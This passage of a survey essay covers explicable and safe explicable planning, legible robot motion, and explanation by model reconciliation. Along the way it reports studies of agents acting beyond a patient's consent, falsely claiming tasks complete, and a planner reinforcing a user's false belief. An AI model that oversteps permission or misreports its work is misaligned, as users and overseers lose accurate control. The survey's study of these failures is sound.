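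In that version of the experiment, the system ignored the shoppers' mistakes and used the correct answers. It asked an average of 11.4 questions per product, and 84 percent of the shoppers found it helpful. When the system used the answers that another group actually gave, the average rose to 21 questions, and only 66 percent found it helpful.

If the tourist wants the square but not the bridge or the market, the agent needs three correct answers. It gives up if it gets a wrong "yes" about the bridge or the market, and it sends the tourist through the market if it gets a wrong "no" about the square. With a 17.3 percent chance of error each time, all three answers are right only 0.827³ = 57 percent of the time.

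Questions about bottlenecks may be especially easy to misunderstand. In an illustration in the paper, the robot says it cannot reach a subgoal and asks, "is this necessary?" A tourist who knows of no other way to the museum could truthfully say yes, meaning that they need the bridge to get there. The agent would take this as a wish to cross the bridge, and would give up on a trip it could have arranged. It would do better to mention the metro first and then ask whether the tourist would mind missing the bridge.

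## A car and a delivery robot that act as people expect

A self-driving car changes lanes on a motorway with a few sharp, exact movements. Its sensors and steering make this safe, but a passenger who imagines driving that way finds it reckless. They are alarmed because the car doesn't drive as they expected, even if they have no unstated wish about where it should go. *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* (Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to motivate *explicable planning*, in which an agent tries to act much as the user's model of it predicts.

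The planner looks for the plan π that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost(π) + α · dist(π, e)

The cost comes from the robot's own model, e is the plan the user expects, and α sets how much extra cost the robot will accept to stay close to that plan. Suppose a delivery robot can carry a tablet computer and a cup of coffee on one tray at a cost of 10, or make separate trips at a total cost of 16. The user expects separate trips, and the single trip has a distance of 1 from that plan. The robot then makes separate trips if α is more than 6.

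### Which actions look sensible

The formula comes from *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning* by Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in which a robot has to darken a room. The easy but startling option is to break the light bulbs in the 2015 preprint, and to stand in front of the window in the version published in 2017. The newer example isolates surprise better, because anyone would object to broken bulbs even if they had expected them.

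Zhang and colleagues assume that people make sense of behaviour by connecting each action with a task, but not that the robot knows what the user expects. In their example, a rover has to put a resource into a store and observe two places. An onlooker sees it drive to a resource and load it, labels both actions "collect", and expects "store" to come next. The rover surprises the onlooker by driving somewhere else, but the onlooker can label this "observe" because one of the two places lies that way. When the rover then turns back without observing anything, no label fits, and the action is inexplicable.

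The *explicability* of a plan is the share of its actions that get a label. So far, that share is three out of four. Zhang and colleagues also define *predictability* as how often the onlooker guesses the next task correctly. The rover's third action was explicable even though the onlooker hadn't predicted it.

The robot learns to imitate people's labels with a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels the items in a sequence, taking neighbouring labels into account. It can then label its own candidate plans before carrying one out. Sreedharan and colleagues call this approach model-free because the robot never builds a full planning model of the user's beliefs.

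A robot could try to raise such a score by adding needless actions. A plan with one odd action out of three scores 0.67, and adding three sensible-looking actions would raise that to 0.83. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely to work, because people judge an action in its context and wouldn't keep labelling pointless actions as useful.

### Three distances for one lane change

Kulkarni and colleagues assume the robot has the user's model, written in the same form as its own. The expected plans are the optimal plans in that model. Three distances, each between 0 and 1, measure how far the robot's plan is from the nearest expected plan.

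Their example is a car that moves into the left lane and only then switches on its left indicator. A lane change takes three "squeezes" to the left, though the paper prints only two in the sensible version of the plan. With all three, the plans are:

- Robot's plan: squeeze, squeeze, squeeze, indicator on.
- Expected plan: indicator on, squeeze, squeeze, squeeze.

The *action distance* compares the sets of different actions in the two plans, A(π) and A(e):

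δ_A = 1 − |A(π) ∩ A(e)| / |A(π) ∪ A(e)|

Both sets contain just "squeeze" and "indicator on", so the distance is 1 − 2/2 = 0. The only error in the robot's plan is the order, which the measure ignores.

The *causal-link distance* applies the same formula to links between actions. A link exists when one action produces something that the next action needs. Suppose the car moves across in three squeezes, and each squeeze after the first needs the car to be where the previous one left it. Both plans then contain two links between squeezes. In the user's model, a squeeze also needs the indicator to be on, so the expected plan has a third link, from turning on the indicator to the first squeeze. The plans share two of the three links, so the distance is 1 − 2/3 = 0.33.

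The *state-sequence distance* compares the two plans step by step. The distance at each step is the share of facts true under at least one plan that are not true under both. If one plan is longer, each extra step counts as a distance of 1. The final result is the average over the steps of the longer plan.

| After step | Robot's plan | Expected plan | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a third across | right lane, indicator on | 1 |
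| 2 | two thirds across | a third across, indicator on | 1 |
| 3 | left lane | two thirds across, indicator on | 1 |
| 4 | left lane, indicator on | left lane, indicator on | 0 |

The average is 0.75, so this measure responds most strongly to the late signal. But it also depends on how many facts each state includes. If every state included three more facts that never change, such as that the car is within the speed limit, the first three distances would each fall to 0.5 and the average to 0.375.

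### From distances to people's judgements

None of the three distances measures how odd a plan looks to a person, so Kulkarni and colleagues learned that from data. They showed simulated drives to 20 people with driving licences, who marked each of the car's actions as explicable or not. A plan's score is the share of explicable actions. In the late-signal example, a driver who objects only to the indicator gives the plan 0.75, and one who also objects to every unsignalled squeeze gives it 0. The researchers used 40 plans for 16 planning problems and had four people judge each plan. One person judged seven plans instead of eight, so there were 159 training samples rather than 160.

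The same drivers answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and the researchers based the user's model on the majority's answers. All 20 wanted the car to signal before changing lanes. The researchers left out two questions on which opinion was divided. The model contradicts the results for another question, about junctions where all four roads have a stop sign. The table shows that 15 of the 20 wanted the car to wait until the junction was clear, but in the model the car goes when its turn comes. The answers are reversed in either the table or the model.

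A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the scores from the three distances. It accounted for 90 percent of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.90), compared with 54 percent for a weighted sum of the distances. Kulkarni and colleagues don't say whether they measured the fit on new plans, and random forests usually fit their training data better than new data.

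An expert wrote both models for the delivery robot, which carries parcels, devices and drinks around an office on a tray. In the user's model, carrying a drink next to a device has a high penalty, because the cup may tip over. The forest was trained on 40 samples and reached an R² of 0.75. The paper describes 20 plans for each of 13 problems, with two people judging each plan. That would give 520 samples rather than 40, so there were probably 20 plans in all.

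### Why the search cannot stop at the first plan

An ordinary planner that explores lower-cost partial plans first can often stop once it finds a plan. Costs only rise as a plan grows, so a partial plan that already has a higher cost can't end up with a lower one. An explicability score, however, can rise or fall as a plan grows. If a car turns left, parks, and then switches on its left indicator, its score is 1 after two actions and 0.67 after three.

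A poor start can also lead to a good plan. If one of the first two actions is odd, the partial plan scores 0.5, but four sensible actions after that raise the score to 0.83. A search that stopped at the finished plan that scored 0.67 would miss this better one.

Kulkarni and colleagues' *reconciliation search* therefore extends the partial plan with the best predicted score, records each complete plan it finds, and continues. It ends when it has considered every plan that stays within a cost limit and never revisits a state. There can be a huge number of such plans, but stopping the search early still gives the best plan found so far. The cost limit also changes the problem slightly, because the definition adds cost and distance, whereas the search looks for the most explicable plan within that limit.

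### What people thought of the plans

The researchers then had new plans rated in the same way, with a cost-optimal plan and an explicable plan for each problem.

| | Car | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Test problems | 13 | 8 |
| People who rated the plans | 10 | 9 |
| Problems where the explicable plan cost more | 7 | 8 |

People scored the car's explicable plan higher than the cost-optimal plan in all 13 problems. In six of them the two plans had equal cost, so the car only had to choose the more explicable one, such as a plan in which it signals before changing lanes. In the other seven, the explicable plan had a higher cost. The delivery robot's explicable plans also scored higher, but all of them had a higher cost because the robot made extra trips to keep drinks away from devices. Plans in which it stacked cups on devices scored lowest.

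These ratings use the same measure that the search tries to maximise. They are good evidence that the robot can predict which actions people will call explicable. The study didn't test whether passengers would feel calmer or supervisors would have less to think about. In the delivery task, people may have marked down the shared tray because they didn't want coffee on their electronics, rather than because they expected the robot to act differently.

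### When the user expects something dangerous

The people who wanted separate trips were right about the coffee, but a user can also be wrong, and then the plan they expect may be dangerous. *Safe Explicable Planning* (Hanni, Boateng and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of a robot that hands a box to a person and can put it down at A or B. The person expects A, which is closer. The robot might knock over a cup at A, and the person can't see whether the cup is full. Knocking over an empty cup hardly matters, but water from a full one could cause an electric shock.

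Suppose the person thinks the cup is empty, so in their model A is worth 11 points and B 10. The cup is full, which lowers A to 6 in the robot's model and leaves B at 10. A robot that adds its own value to α times the person's chooses A whenever α is more than 4. The designer would have to know in advance which weight was too high, although the two values may not even be on the same scale.

Safe explicable planning replaces the weight with a limit. The robot chooses the policy π with the highest value in the user's model, subject to

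V(π, s) ≥ δ · V*(s) for every state s

V is the expected total reward in the robot's own model, V* is the best it could achieve, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer sets. With δ = 0.9, the robot rejects any option worth less than 9 and puts the box at B, however firmly the person expects A. If the cup is empty, A is the best choice in both models, and the robot puts the box there. Because the limit applies in every state, it still holds if something unplanned happens halfway through the task.

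The method treats a policy as safe if it earns enough reward, and Hanni and colleagues acknowledge that this is an assumption. In one of their test worlds, the best route earns 94 points and the longest safe detour earns 90, so they suggest a limit of 90/94, or about 0.957. This limit allows the robot to take the detour, but it also allows a 2 percent chance of an accident with a 200-point penalty, because that lowers the expected reward by the same four points. The formula also works only when values are positive. If the best policy is worth −10 and the limit is δ = 0.9, the robot must achieve at least −9, which not even the best policy does.

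When a policy must be good in every state, there is usually no single best policy, because one may be better from the kitchen and another from the hall. An exact search finds every policy that no other permitted policy beats. It starts from the robot's own best policy and changes one action at a time for the worse, until it reaches the limit. A faster, greedy search starts from the same policy and makes any permitted change that improves the policy in the user's model.

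Hanni and colleagues state that the greedy search always ends at one of the unbeaten policies, but it can get stuck at a policy that another one beats. Suppose the robot has four points to use and passes through two rooms. A change in the first room uses 3 points and is worth 1 to the user, while a change in the second room uses 3 and is worth 5. If the search tries the first room first, it makes that change and has too few points left for the other. Changing only the second room would have been better for the user, whichever room the robot started in.

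The greedy search is much faster than the exact search. A grid with 16 states and four actions has about 4.3 billion policies. With δ = 0.9, the exact search evaluated about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found three unbeaten ones. The greedy search evaluated 19 in less than a second.

In that grid, the robot walks beside a cliff. It never slips, but the user thinks it might and expects it to keep as far from the edge as possible. The safe explicable policies keep some distance from the edge without going all the way round. In another simulation, the robot collects coins in a cave while a monster chases it. The user thinks the robot's movements are unreliable and expects it to settle for one coin. With δ = 0.9, the robot collects both coins but takes a longer route to stay away from the monster. In both worlds the user overestimates the danger, so the limit mainly keeps the robot from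 wasting effort to meet the user's expectations.

An experiment with a real robot tested a case where the user underestimates the danger. The robot had to bring a napkin to a dining table, and the user expected it to reach over and put the napkin beside her plate. A vase of water was in the way. The robot's own best plan was to leave the napkin by the vase, far from her. With δ = 0.85, it drove round to her side of the table and put the napkin by the plate. With δ = 0.8, it moved the vase out of the way first. In all these experiments, the researchers decided what the user expected and didn't ask anyone whether the robot's behaviour matched.

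### Learning what people expect

A robot that moves continuously has too many possible policies to list, and the user's model is rarely available. In *explicable policy search*, which Gong and Zhang introduced in 2022, people see pairs of movements and say which one they would expect. The robot uses their answers to learn a reward function that is high for expected behaviour. It then maximises a weighted sum of this reward and its own, which brings back the problem of choosing the weight.

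In *Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025), the robot maximises the learned reward for expected behaviour while keeping its task reward above a threshold and each safety cost below its own limit. Because safety is measured separately, good progress on the task can't make up for running into something. The method also tries to respect these limits while the robot is learning. It can violate them because it relies on approximations, and it then adjusts the policy to reduce the violation.

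In one simulation, the user worries about vases but doesn't know that some areas of the floor are hazardous. Two methods that followed the user's expectations, one alone and one in a weighted sum, sent the robot through the hazardous areas. The new method kept the robot out of those areas and well away from the vases. The comparison is somewhat one-sided, because the other two methods had no safety limits.

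In another test, every method had a limit on safety costs. The user expected the robot to press two buttons on its way to a goal, but the robot's task was only to get there quickly. With the new method, the robot pressed one button. With the weighted sum, it also pressed one but took a longer route.

The researchers also had a robot arm pass cups to a person across a table with a glass on it, using an empty plastic bottle as the glass. When the arm did exactly what the person expected, it knocked the glass over. Under the weighted method it lifted the glass out of the way, and under the new method it pushed the glass aside, which took fewer movements. The person might well have preferred the glass lifted, but the researchers again assumed the user's expectations instead of collecting them.

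### Expectations that change while the user watches

A person who sees a robot do something surprising may expect it next time. Hanni and Zhang (2021), in *Generating Active Explicable Plans in Human-Robot Teaming*, give the example of a robot that fetches four valuables from a burning building. Its supervisor expects it to take the shortest route, which begins with item D. The robot is sensitive to heat, so it fetches C first to avoid a long corridor near the fire. From this, the supervisor can guess that it is avoiding the fire. The optimal plan would later take the robot through a short passage near the flames, which would confuse the supervisor. A slightly longer route around the passage would fit what the supervisor has just learned.

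An *active explicable* planner assigns a probability to each model the user might have and updates these probabilities after every action. It scores each action by how likely the user is to expect it at that moment, and weighs the average score against the plan's cost.

Hanni and Zhang tested the idea with 60 people, who watched a taxi choose four of eight guests to collect. Distant guests paid double. The participants heard that it was early morning, which suggested light traffic, but traffic was heavy. Twenty people saw each plan, revealed one guest at a time.

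| Plan | Distance of the four guests | Payoff | Active explicability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-optimal | far, near, far, near | 5.2 | 0.123 |
| Explicable, with fixed expectations | far, far, far, far | −2.4 | 0.161 |
| Active explicable | far, near, near, near | 4.2 | 0.143 |

A small calculation shows why the order matters. Suppose an observer gives heavy traffic a probability of 20 percent after the first guest. A near guest is three times as likely in heavy traffic as in light traffic, and a far guest is three times as likely in light traffic as in heavy. If the next three guests are all near, the probability of heavy traffic rises to 43, then 69, then 87 percent. If they are near, far and near, it rises to 43 percent, falls back to 20, and rises to 43 again.

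The participants' answers followed this pattern. Those who saw the active explicable plan came to believe that traffic was heavy, those who saw the cost-optimal plan had mixed opinions, and those who saw the plan with fixed expectations became convinced that traffic was light. The taxi lost money by doing what people expected, and it also gave them evidence for a false belief. Kulkarni and colleagues had noted the risk that a robot could deceive people by conforming to their mistakes. Explaining the traffic would avoid this but take some of the user's attention.

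Participants also reported less mental effort with the active explicable plan than with the cost-optimal one (p = 0.016). The evidence for a difference from the plan with fixed expectations was weaker (p = 0.064). The explicability scores in the table come from the planner's formula, not from participants, so the study shows that people revised their beliefs but not that they found one plan more natural than another.

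### Predictable and legible motion

Explicable planning assumes that the user knows the robot's goal. Someone who doesn't know the goal needs behaviour that reveals it. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) credits the roboticist Anca Dragan and colleagues with separating the two cases. Robohub's account of their work, *Planning robot motions that humans can relate to*, explains that people who collaborate infer actions from goals and goals from actions. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal work it out quickly.

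Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups that stand side by side. A straight path is the most predictable, but for most of the way it could lead to either cup. If the arm swings out early towards the far side of its cup, the goal is clear sooner, though the path is longer and looks odd to someone who already knew which cup it wanted. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for legibility, which averages the probability that an observer assigns to the true goal over the whole movement:

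legibility = ∫ P(true goal | motion up to t) · f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger early on, when a hint is most useful. With four steps weighted 4, 3, 2 and 1, a straight path might give probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for a legibility of 0.64. A curved path with 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 would score 0.85.

Legible motion can be useful when people supervise a robot. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which legible motion conveyed the robot's intent better, drew more informative feedback and improved people's trust and sense of safety. This could matter when a goal is only partly stated, because if the robot has filled in something the user left out, the user may no longer know what it is trying to do. A robot designed only to move predictably gives such a user little help.

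Kulkarni and colleagues point out that people share a common-sense idea of movement, roughly that things go straight to where they are going, so a robot hardly needs to learn the observer's model. It has no similar guide to how someone expects an office delivery to proceed, which makes whole tasks harder than motion in this respect. People also react to much besides motion. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot could cross a room along the same path carrying either a cup or a knife.

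*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that robots move more predictably as uncertainty increases and give cues about what they will do next. When a robot can't make its intention clear through motion alone, it should give way or ask.

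## One task judged by outcome and by expectation

A robot can do what its user expects and still bring back the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks an office robot for a contract. They want the signed copy but don't say so, because they believe the copy in drawer 1 is the signed one. A colleague has since moved the signed copy to drawer 2 and left an unsigned one in its place. The stated goal is *contract delivered*, but the full goal also includes *signed copy delivered*.

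The robot knows what each drawer contains and has three plans. The user expects it to open drawer 1 and bring back what it finds there, so this plan has a distance of 0. Each total is a plan's cost plus α times its distance, which an explicable planner minimizes.

| Plan | Cost | Distance | Total, α = 1 | Total, α = 5 | Signed copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: print a new copy | 4 | 0.9 | 4.9 | 8.5 | No |
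| B: fetch the copy in drawer 2 | 6 | 0.7 | 6.7 | 9.5 | Yes |
| E: fetch the copy in drawer 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | No |

Printing has the lowest total when 4 + 0.9α is less than 5, or when α is below about 1.11. Above that, the robot goes to drawer 1. It never goes to drawer 2, because plan E has both a lower cost and a smaller distance than plan B. Other ways of combining cost and distance would also reject plan B, unless they rewarded higher cost or greater distance.

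An outcome-aligned robot that knows the full goal rules out plans A and E and fetches the signed copy from drawer 2. The explicable planner would do the same if somebody added *signed copy delivered* to its goal. Explicable planning, as Sreedharan and colleagues define it, chooses among plans that are valid in the robot's own model, and plan B would be the only one left. The distance helps the robot choose between ways of reaching its goal, but it can't add a missing signature requirement to that goal. The goal alignment algorithm could recover the requirement, because the copy in drawer 1 is signed in the user's model.

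### When one plan serves both aims

If the user had heard about the move, they would expect the robot to go to drawer 2, so plan B would have a distance of 0. If plan E then had a distance of 0.7, plan B would have the lowest total for any α above about 2.22. At those values, the robot would bring the signed copy even though nobody had told it that the signature matters.

One plan can therefore serve both aims if the robot can carry out the plan the user expects and that plan achieves the full goal in the robot's model. The user can be wrong about the printer or drawer 3, as long as they are right about how this plan affects the things they care about.

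Even then, the two aims can lead to different choices. Suppose another signed copy is already on the robot's tray, and delivering it has a plan cost of only 3. An outcome-aligned robot would deliver that copy, and the user would be surprised but satisfied. An explicable robot with a large enough α would still go to the drawer. The two robots are sure to make the same choice only if the expected plan is also the lowest-cost way to achieve the full goal, or if the user cares about the means and the full goal includes them.

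The aims conflict when the expected plan doesn't achieve the full goal, as with the unsigned copy in drawer 1. *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) points out that if the robot can't carry out the expected plan at all, it has to talk to the user to reach a common understanding.

### A shortcut through an office

Now suppose the shortest way to drawer 2 leads through the office of a lawyer who is working with the door shut. The user wouldn't want the robot to go in. Plan B takes this shortcut and still costs 6, while a new plan, C, uses the corridor and costs 8. Both plans end with the signed copy on the user's desk and the robot back at its dock, so a robot that tests only the end state chooses the lower-cost plan, B, and walks in on the lawyer.

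Adding *robot outside the office* to the goal doesn't help, because the robot has left the office by the end. The designer has to record the visit in the model, and can do so by adding a fluent, *office undisturbed*, that is true at the start. Entering the office makes it false, and no action makes it true again. Once the goal includes this fluent, only plan C achieves the goal. The fluent works the same way as *no pot moved* in the balcony example.

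Exceptions complicate the model. If the user wouldn't mind the robot going in with the lawyer's permission, the model needs two versions of the action for going in. One requires permission and leaves *office undisturbed* true, while the other needs no permission and makes it false. The model also needs an action for knocking, but the lawyer may say no, and a planner that gives every action one certain result can't represent that.

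Another approach is to check the robot's conduct whenever a safety condition applies. In *IS-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated household tasks, each condition has a trigger that determines when it applies. A plan passes only if the final state meets the goal and the robot has respected every condition that was triggered. In the contract task, reaching the lawyer's door could trigger the condition that the robot must have permission to enter.

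Roboticists have recently paid more attention to this kind of harm. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that picks up a bag of chips as planned but grips it so hard that it crushes them. They call this *action misalignment*, meaning that the plan looks right but the robot carries it out in a way that goes against what people want. A more careful test of the end state could catch this mistake because the crushed chips are still there afterwards, whereas the visit to the lawyer leaves no trace for such a test to find.

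*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this sort of harm occurs during a task. It tested nine language models on 243 household tasks in simulated rooms with an average of 12 possible hazards, such as a metal spoon in the microwave. A program checked every step as well as the final state. At its safest, Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 90 percent of the tasks, but only 78 percent without causing a hazard.

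When the models reviewed their plans before acting, an average of 67 percent of the unsafe runs had hazards only during the task. A safety check of the final state would have missed all of these. Another 19 percent had hazards only at the end, and 14 percent had both. The share depends on the model. With Gemini 3 Pro, 62 percent of the unsafe runs failed because of something the robot left behind, such as an open fridge. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so the success rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

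Behaving well during the task isn't enough either. In a simulated household in *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a small child asks the robot for a blue cup of wine that she thinks is juice. Just refusing would leave the cup within her reach, so the robot passes only if it also moves the cup away. Kim and colleagues therefore check where objects end up as well as which commands the robot gave and in what order.

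### What the robot has to know about the office

A planner can respect *office undisturbed* only if somebody has put it in the goal or the robot has worked out that it belongs there. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots work out such conditions unprompted, using 550 simulated scenes in which a robot could reach an everyday goal either by following an unstated social norm or by breaking it. Three models that read images and text planned the robot's actions. Without a hint, they reached the goal in 67.4 percent of trials but followed the norm in 24.7 percent.

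The results for private rooms come closest to the contract task. Without a stated rule, the planners reached the goal in 68 of 150 trials but followed the norm in just one. When the researchers stated the rule, the planners followed it in 107. Across all the scenes, stating the rule also made planners more likely to sacrifice the goal for the norm or the norm for the goal.

General reminders of good manners helped little. Gemini 3 Pro followed the norm in 21.6 percent of scenes without help, and in 24.5 percent when it received five general norms from a large collection. With a written description of the relevant objects and their locations, it followed the norm in 67.1 percent, although the description didn't mention the norm. But people wrote these descriptions, and choosing which facts to include was part of the robot's task. With hints from a small model trained to produce them from the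 image, Gemini followed the norm in 50.2 percent. The office robot would probably gain more from learning that somebody is working behind the shut door than from a reminder to respect people's privacy.

A robot can also notice an effect without knowing that somebody minds it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) gives the example of a robot that sees the scratch it has made on a wall but doesn't know that the scratch is unwelcome. Users could provide some of this information in advance. *Is it always watching?* (2025), on privacy concerns about home robots, recommends letting people lock the robot out of certain rooms. A simple lock would mean the user didn't have to foresee the trip to drawer 2, but it would keep the robot out even when the lawyer was happy to let it in.

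The robot also has to understand the limits of a permission. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) used 47 simulations based on real cases to test software agents that help patients obtain care. In one, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed the agent to contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, and cited the earlier consent. An office robot with a single fluent for *permission given* could make the same mistake. To avoid it, the robot would need to record who gave permission, for which room and for what purpose.

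Such mistakes were common. The agents achieved every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 (28 percent) of those. The most common problem was acting without permission. The agents don't seem to have been taking shortcuts, because successful runs that broke a rule averaged 80 steps, compared with 56 for those that didn't. Reading guidance about consent may have helped a little. Agents that read it acted without permission in 29 percent of runs, compared with 39 percent for those that didn't.

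Some rule violations wouldn't bother the user. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 runs with a perfect outcome score contained at least one procedural violation. One common violation was sending text to the user in the same message as a tool call, which few users would care about. Figures like these show that outcome tests miss many violations, but they don't measure how many of those conflict with the user's full goal.

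### Why aim for the outcome

The user expected the robot to go to drawer 1 only because they thought the signed copy was there. If they had known it had been moved, they would have wanted the robot to go to drawer 2. Gabriel asks what an agent should do when a person lacks important information about their situation. In the original task the answer is easy, because going to drawer 2 gives the user what they meant to ask for and harms nobody. A robot that sticks to the expected plan can't use anything it knows that the user doesn't, so the user loses more when the robot knows more.

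But the robot may get no warning when it has missed part of the full goal. If it knows about the signature but not the office, it takes the shortcut and judges by its own test that it succeeded. The user pictured a trip to drawer 1, so they had no reason to mention the lawyer. Asking what the user would have wanted if they had known the facts gives the right answer here too, but the robot can't work out that answer from the contract's location alone.

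The user may not be able to rely on the robot's own account of the outcome either. In the patient simulations, the agent clearly claimed in 717 final reports that the work was complete. In 233 of these cases (32 percent), it hadn't achieved everything it was supposed to.

Expectations can make an outcome-aligned robot safer. Suppose it considers only plans that deliver the signed copy, then chooses the one with the lowest cost plus α times distance. Plan C, the corridor route, is closer to what the user had in mind, so suppose its distance is 0.5. Its total, 8 + 0.5α, is lower than plan B's, 6 + 0.7α, when α is above 10. The robot then avoids the office although nobody has told it to. But this requires a large α and a distance measure that depends on the route. If distance depended only on which drawers the robot opened, it would be the same for both plans and the robot would take the shortcut.

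### Why do what people expect

The user pictured the robot going to drawer 1 without disturbing anybody. A robot that stays close to what the user pictured can respect many wishes like this one without a list of them. Its behaviour is also easier to check while it works, because a user who sees it turn towards the lawyer's office can call it back before it opens the door. Sinha and colleagues add that people feel safer around robots whose movements they can predict.

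Behaving as expected can also help a robot earn enough trust to finish its work. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi and Sreedharan, 2021) models a supervisor who watches a robot less often as trust grows, and who may stop it when it does something unexpected. Suppose the robot can deliver the signed copy in an expected way that takes 9 units of effort or a surprising way that takes 6, and an interruption adds 10. If the user watches half the time and stops any surprising plan they see, that plan takes 6 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 units on average, so the robot should do what the user expects. Once the user watches only one errand in ten, the surprising plan takes 7 on average and becomes the better choice.

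But this means the robot starts surprising the user just when the user has mostly stopped watching. Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's own model of the task, including its goal, is correct. If the robot has misread the goal, the user's trust makes the mistake harder to catch. Chakraborti and colleagues also suspect that people will have less need for expected behaviour as they get used to a robot's quirks.

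Watching closely doesn't help if the expected plan is wrong, as it was with the balcony door. Chakraborti and colleagues also note that an agent can behave as expected while pursuing a different goal.

Expectations also mix wishes with predictions. Chakraborti and colleagues discuss a robot that doesn't vacuum while elderly people are asleep. They may not want it to vacuum then, or they may simply not expect anyone to design a robot that would. In the contract task, the user wants the robot to stay out of the office but only predicts that it will open drawer 1. A distance measure counts departures from both, and the robot can't use it to work out which one matters to the user.

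Chakraborti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the car and delivery-robot study, acknowledge that its ratings may have mixed up outcome and expectation. A robot trained on such ratings may serve its users better as a result, but its success is weaker evidence that people value expected behaviour for its own sake.

The most serious objection is that expected behaviour can preserve the false belief that caused the problem, as it did for people who watched the taxi collect only distant guests. Suppose the user is 90 percent sure that the signed copy of a contract is in drawer 1, but the copy there is unsigned. They are certain that the robot would fetch the copy in drawer 1 if it were signed, and think there is a 50 percent chance that the robot would fetch it even if it were unsigned. When the robot brings them that copy, their confidence that it is signed should rise to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1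 × 0.5), or about 95 percent. If they put it in an envelope without looking, they send off an unsigned contract. If they look, they may conclude that nobody ever signed the contract.

Fetching the right copy from drawer 2 avoids both mistakes, but a user who wasn't watching will still believe the signed copy belongs in drawer 1 and may go there themselves next time. The robot could prevent this by telling them the signed copy is now in drawer 2. If it told them before setting off, they would also expect it to go to drawer 2.

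## A rescue robot that can also explain itself: correcting the user's model

When the office robot tells its user that the signed contract has moved, it changes the user's expectations instead of its own plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a method in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They objected that earlier planners explained a plan only in terms of their own model, which the user might not share. In model reconciliation, the agent looks for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes its plan look right to the user.

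Let M be the user's model of the agent, E a set of corrections, and M + E the user's model after they have heard and believed those corrections. The explanation of a plan π is

the smallest E such that π is optimal in M + E

Each correction changes one fluent in the starting situation, one precondition or effect of an action, or one part of the goal. Suppose the user knows that a trip to drawer 1 costs 5 and a trip to drawer 2 costs 6. If the robot says only that drawer 2 holds a signed copy, the user may think drawer 1 does too, so drawer 1 still looks better. The robot also has to say that the copy in drawer 1 is unsigned. Those two facts are enough, even if the user is also wrong about the printer.

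To find the corrections, the robot starts from the user's model and changes one item at a time, re-solving the planning problem after each change, until its own plan is optimal in the changed model. If the two models differ in ten items, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of corrections.

### Three ways through a damaged building

Researchers usually illustrate the method with a robot that explores a building after a disaster while its commander waits outside with a map from before the collapse. In *Balancing Explicability and Explanations in Human-Aware Planning* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2019), the robot has to photograph a certain spot, and the commander expects it to use a passage that is now blocked.

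The robot's best route runs through an opening that the collapse created. To justify it, the robot has to give the commander three facts: the expected passage is blocked, and two stretches of the new route are clear. It could instead clear rubble from another corridor and go that way. This takes more work, but the robot only has to tell the commander that the expected passage is blocked, because the corridor with the rubble then looks to the commander like the best route left.

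Even the route closest to what the commander expects needs an explanation, so the 2019 planner chooses the plan and the explanation together. It considers plans that work in the robot's model and are optimal in the user's corrected model, and picks the one with the lowest value of

|E| + α · (C(π) − C*)

|E| is the number of facts the robot has to explain, C(π) is the plan's cost to the robot, and C* is the cost of the robot's best plan. The number α says how many facts the robot will explain to save one unit of cost. A higher α therefore makes this robot conform less, whereas in the formula for the car and the delivery robot it made them conform more.

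The table applies the formula to the average lengths and costs from the researchers' rescue maps. The averages come from different sets of maps, so the example only illustrates the calculation.

| Plan | Facts explained | Cost | Total, α = 0.1 | Total, α = 0.3 | Total, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the commander expects | 0 | 16 | 1.05 | 3.15 | 10.5 |
| A mixture | 1 | 8.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 4 |
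| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The robot does what the commander expects when α is below about 0.13, explains its best plan when α is above 0.5, and mixes the two between those values. The designer sets α and might choose a low value for a Mars rover that can send few messages. Computation is the main obstacle. On one simulated bartending problem, the planner took about 300 times as long with ten differences between the models as with two.

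*Expectation-Aware Planning* (Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2019) treats explaining as one more action in the plan, so the planner can account for limits on communication, such as a radio that works only in certain rooms. Ordinary actions can also correct the user's model. For example, a robot that picks up a heavy pot in front of its owner doesn't need to tell them that it can lift it.

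All these methods assume that the robot knows the user's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a 2018 extension for robots that don't. The extension looks for an explanation that works for every model the user might have, so some users will probably hear things they already know.

### Do people explain plans this way?

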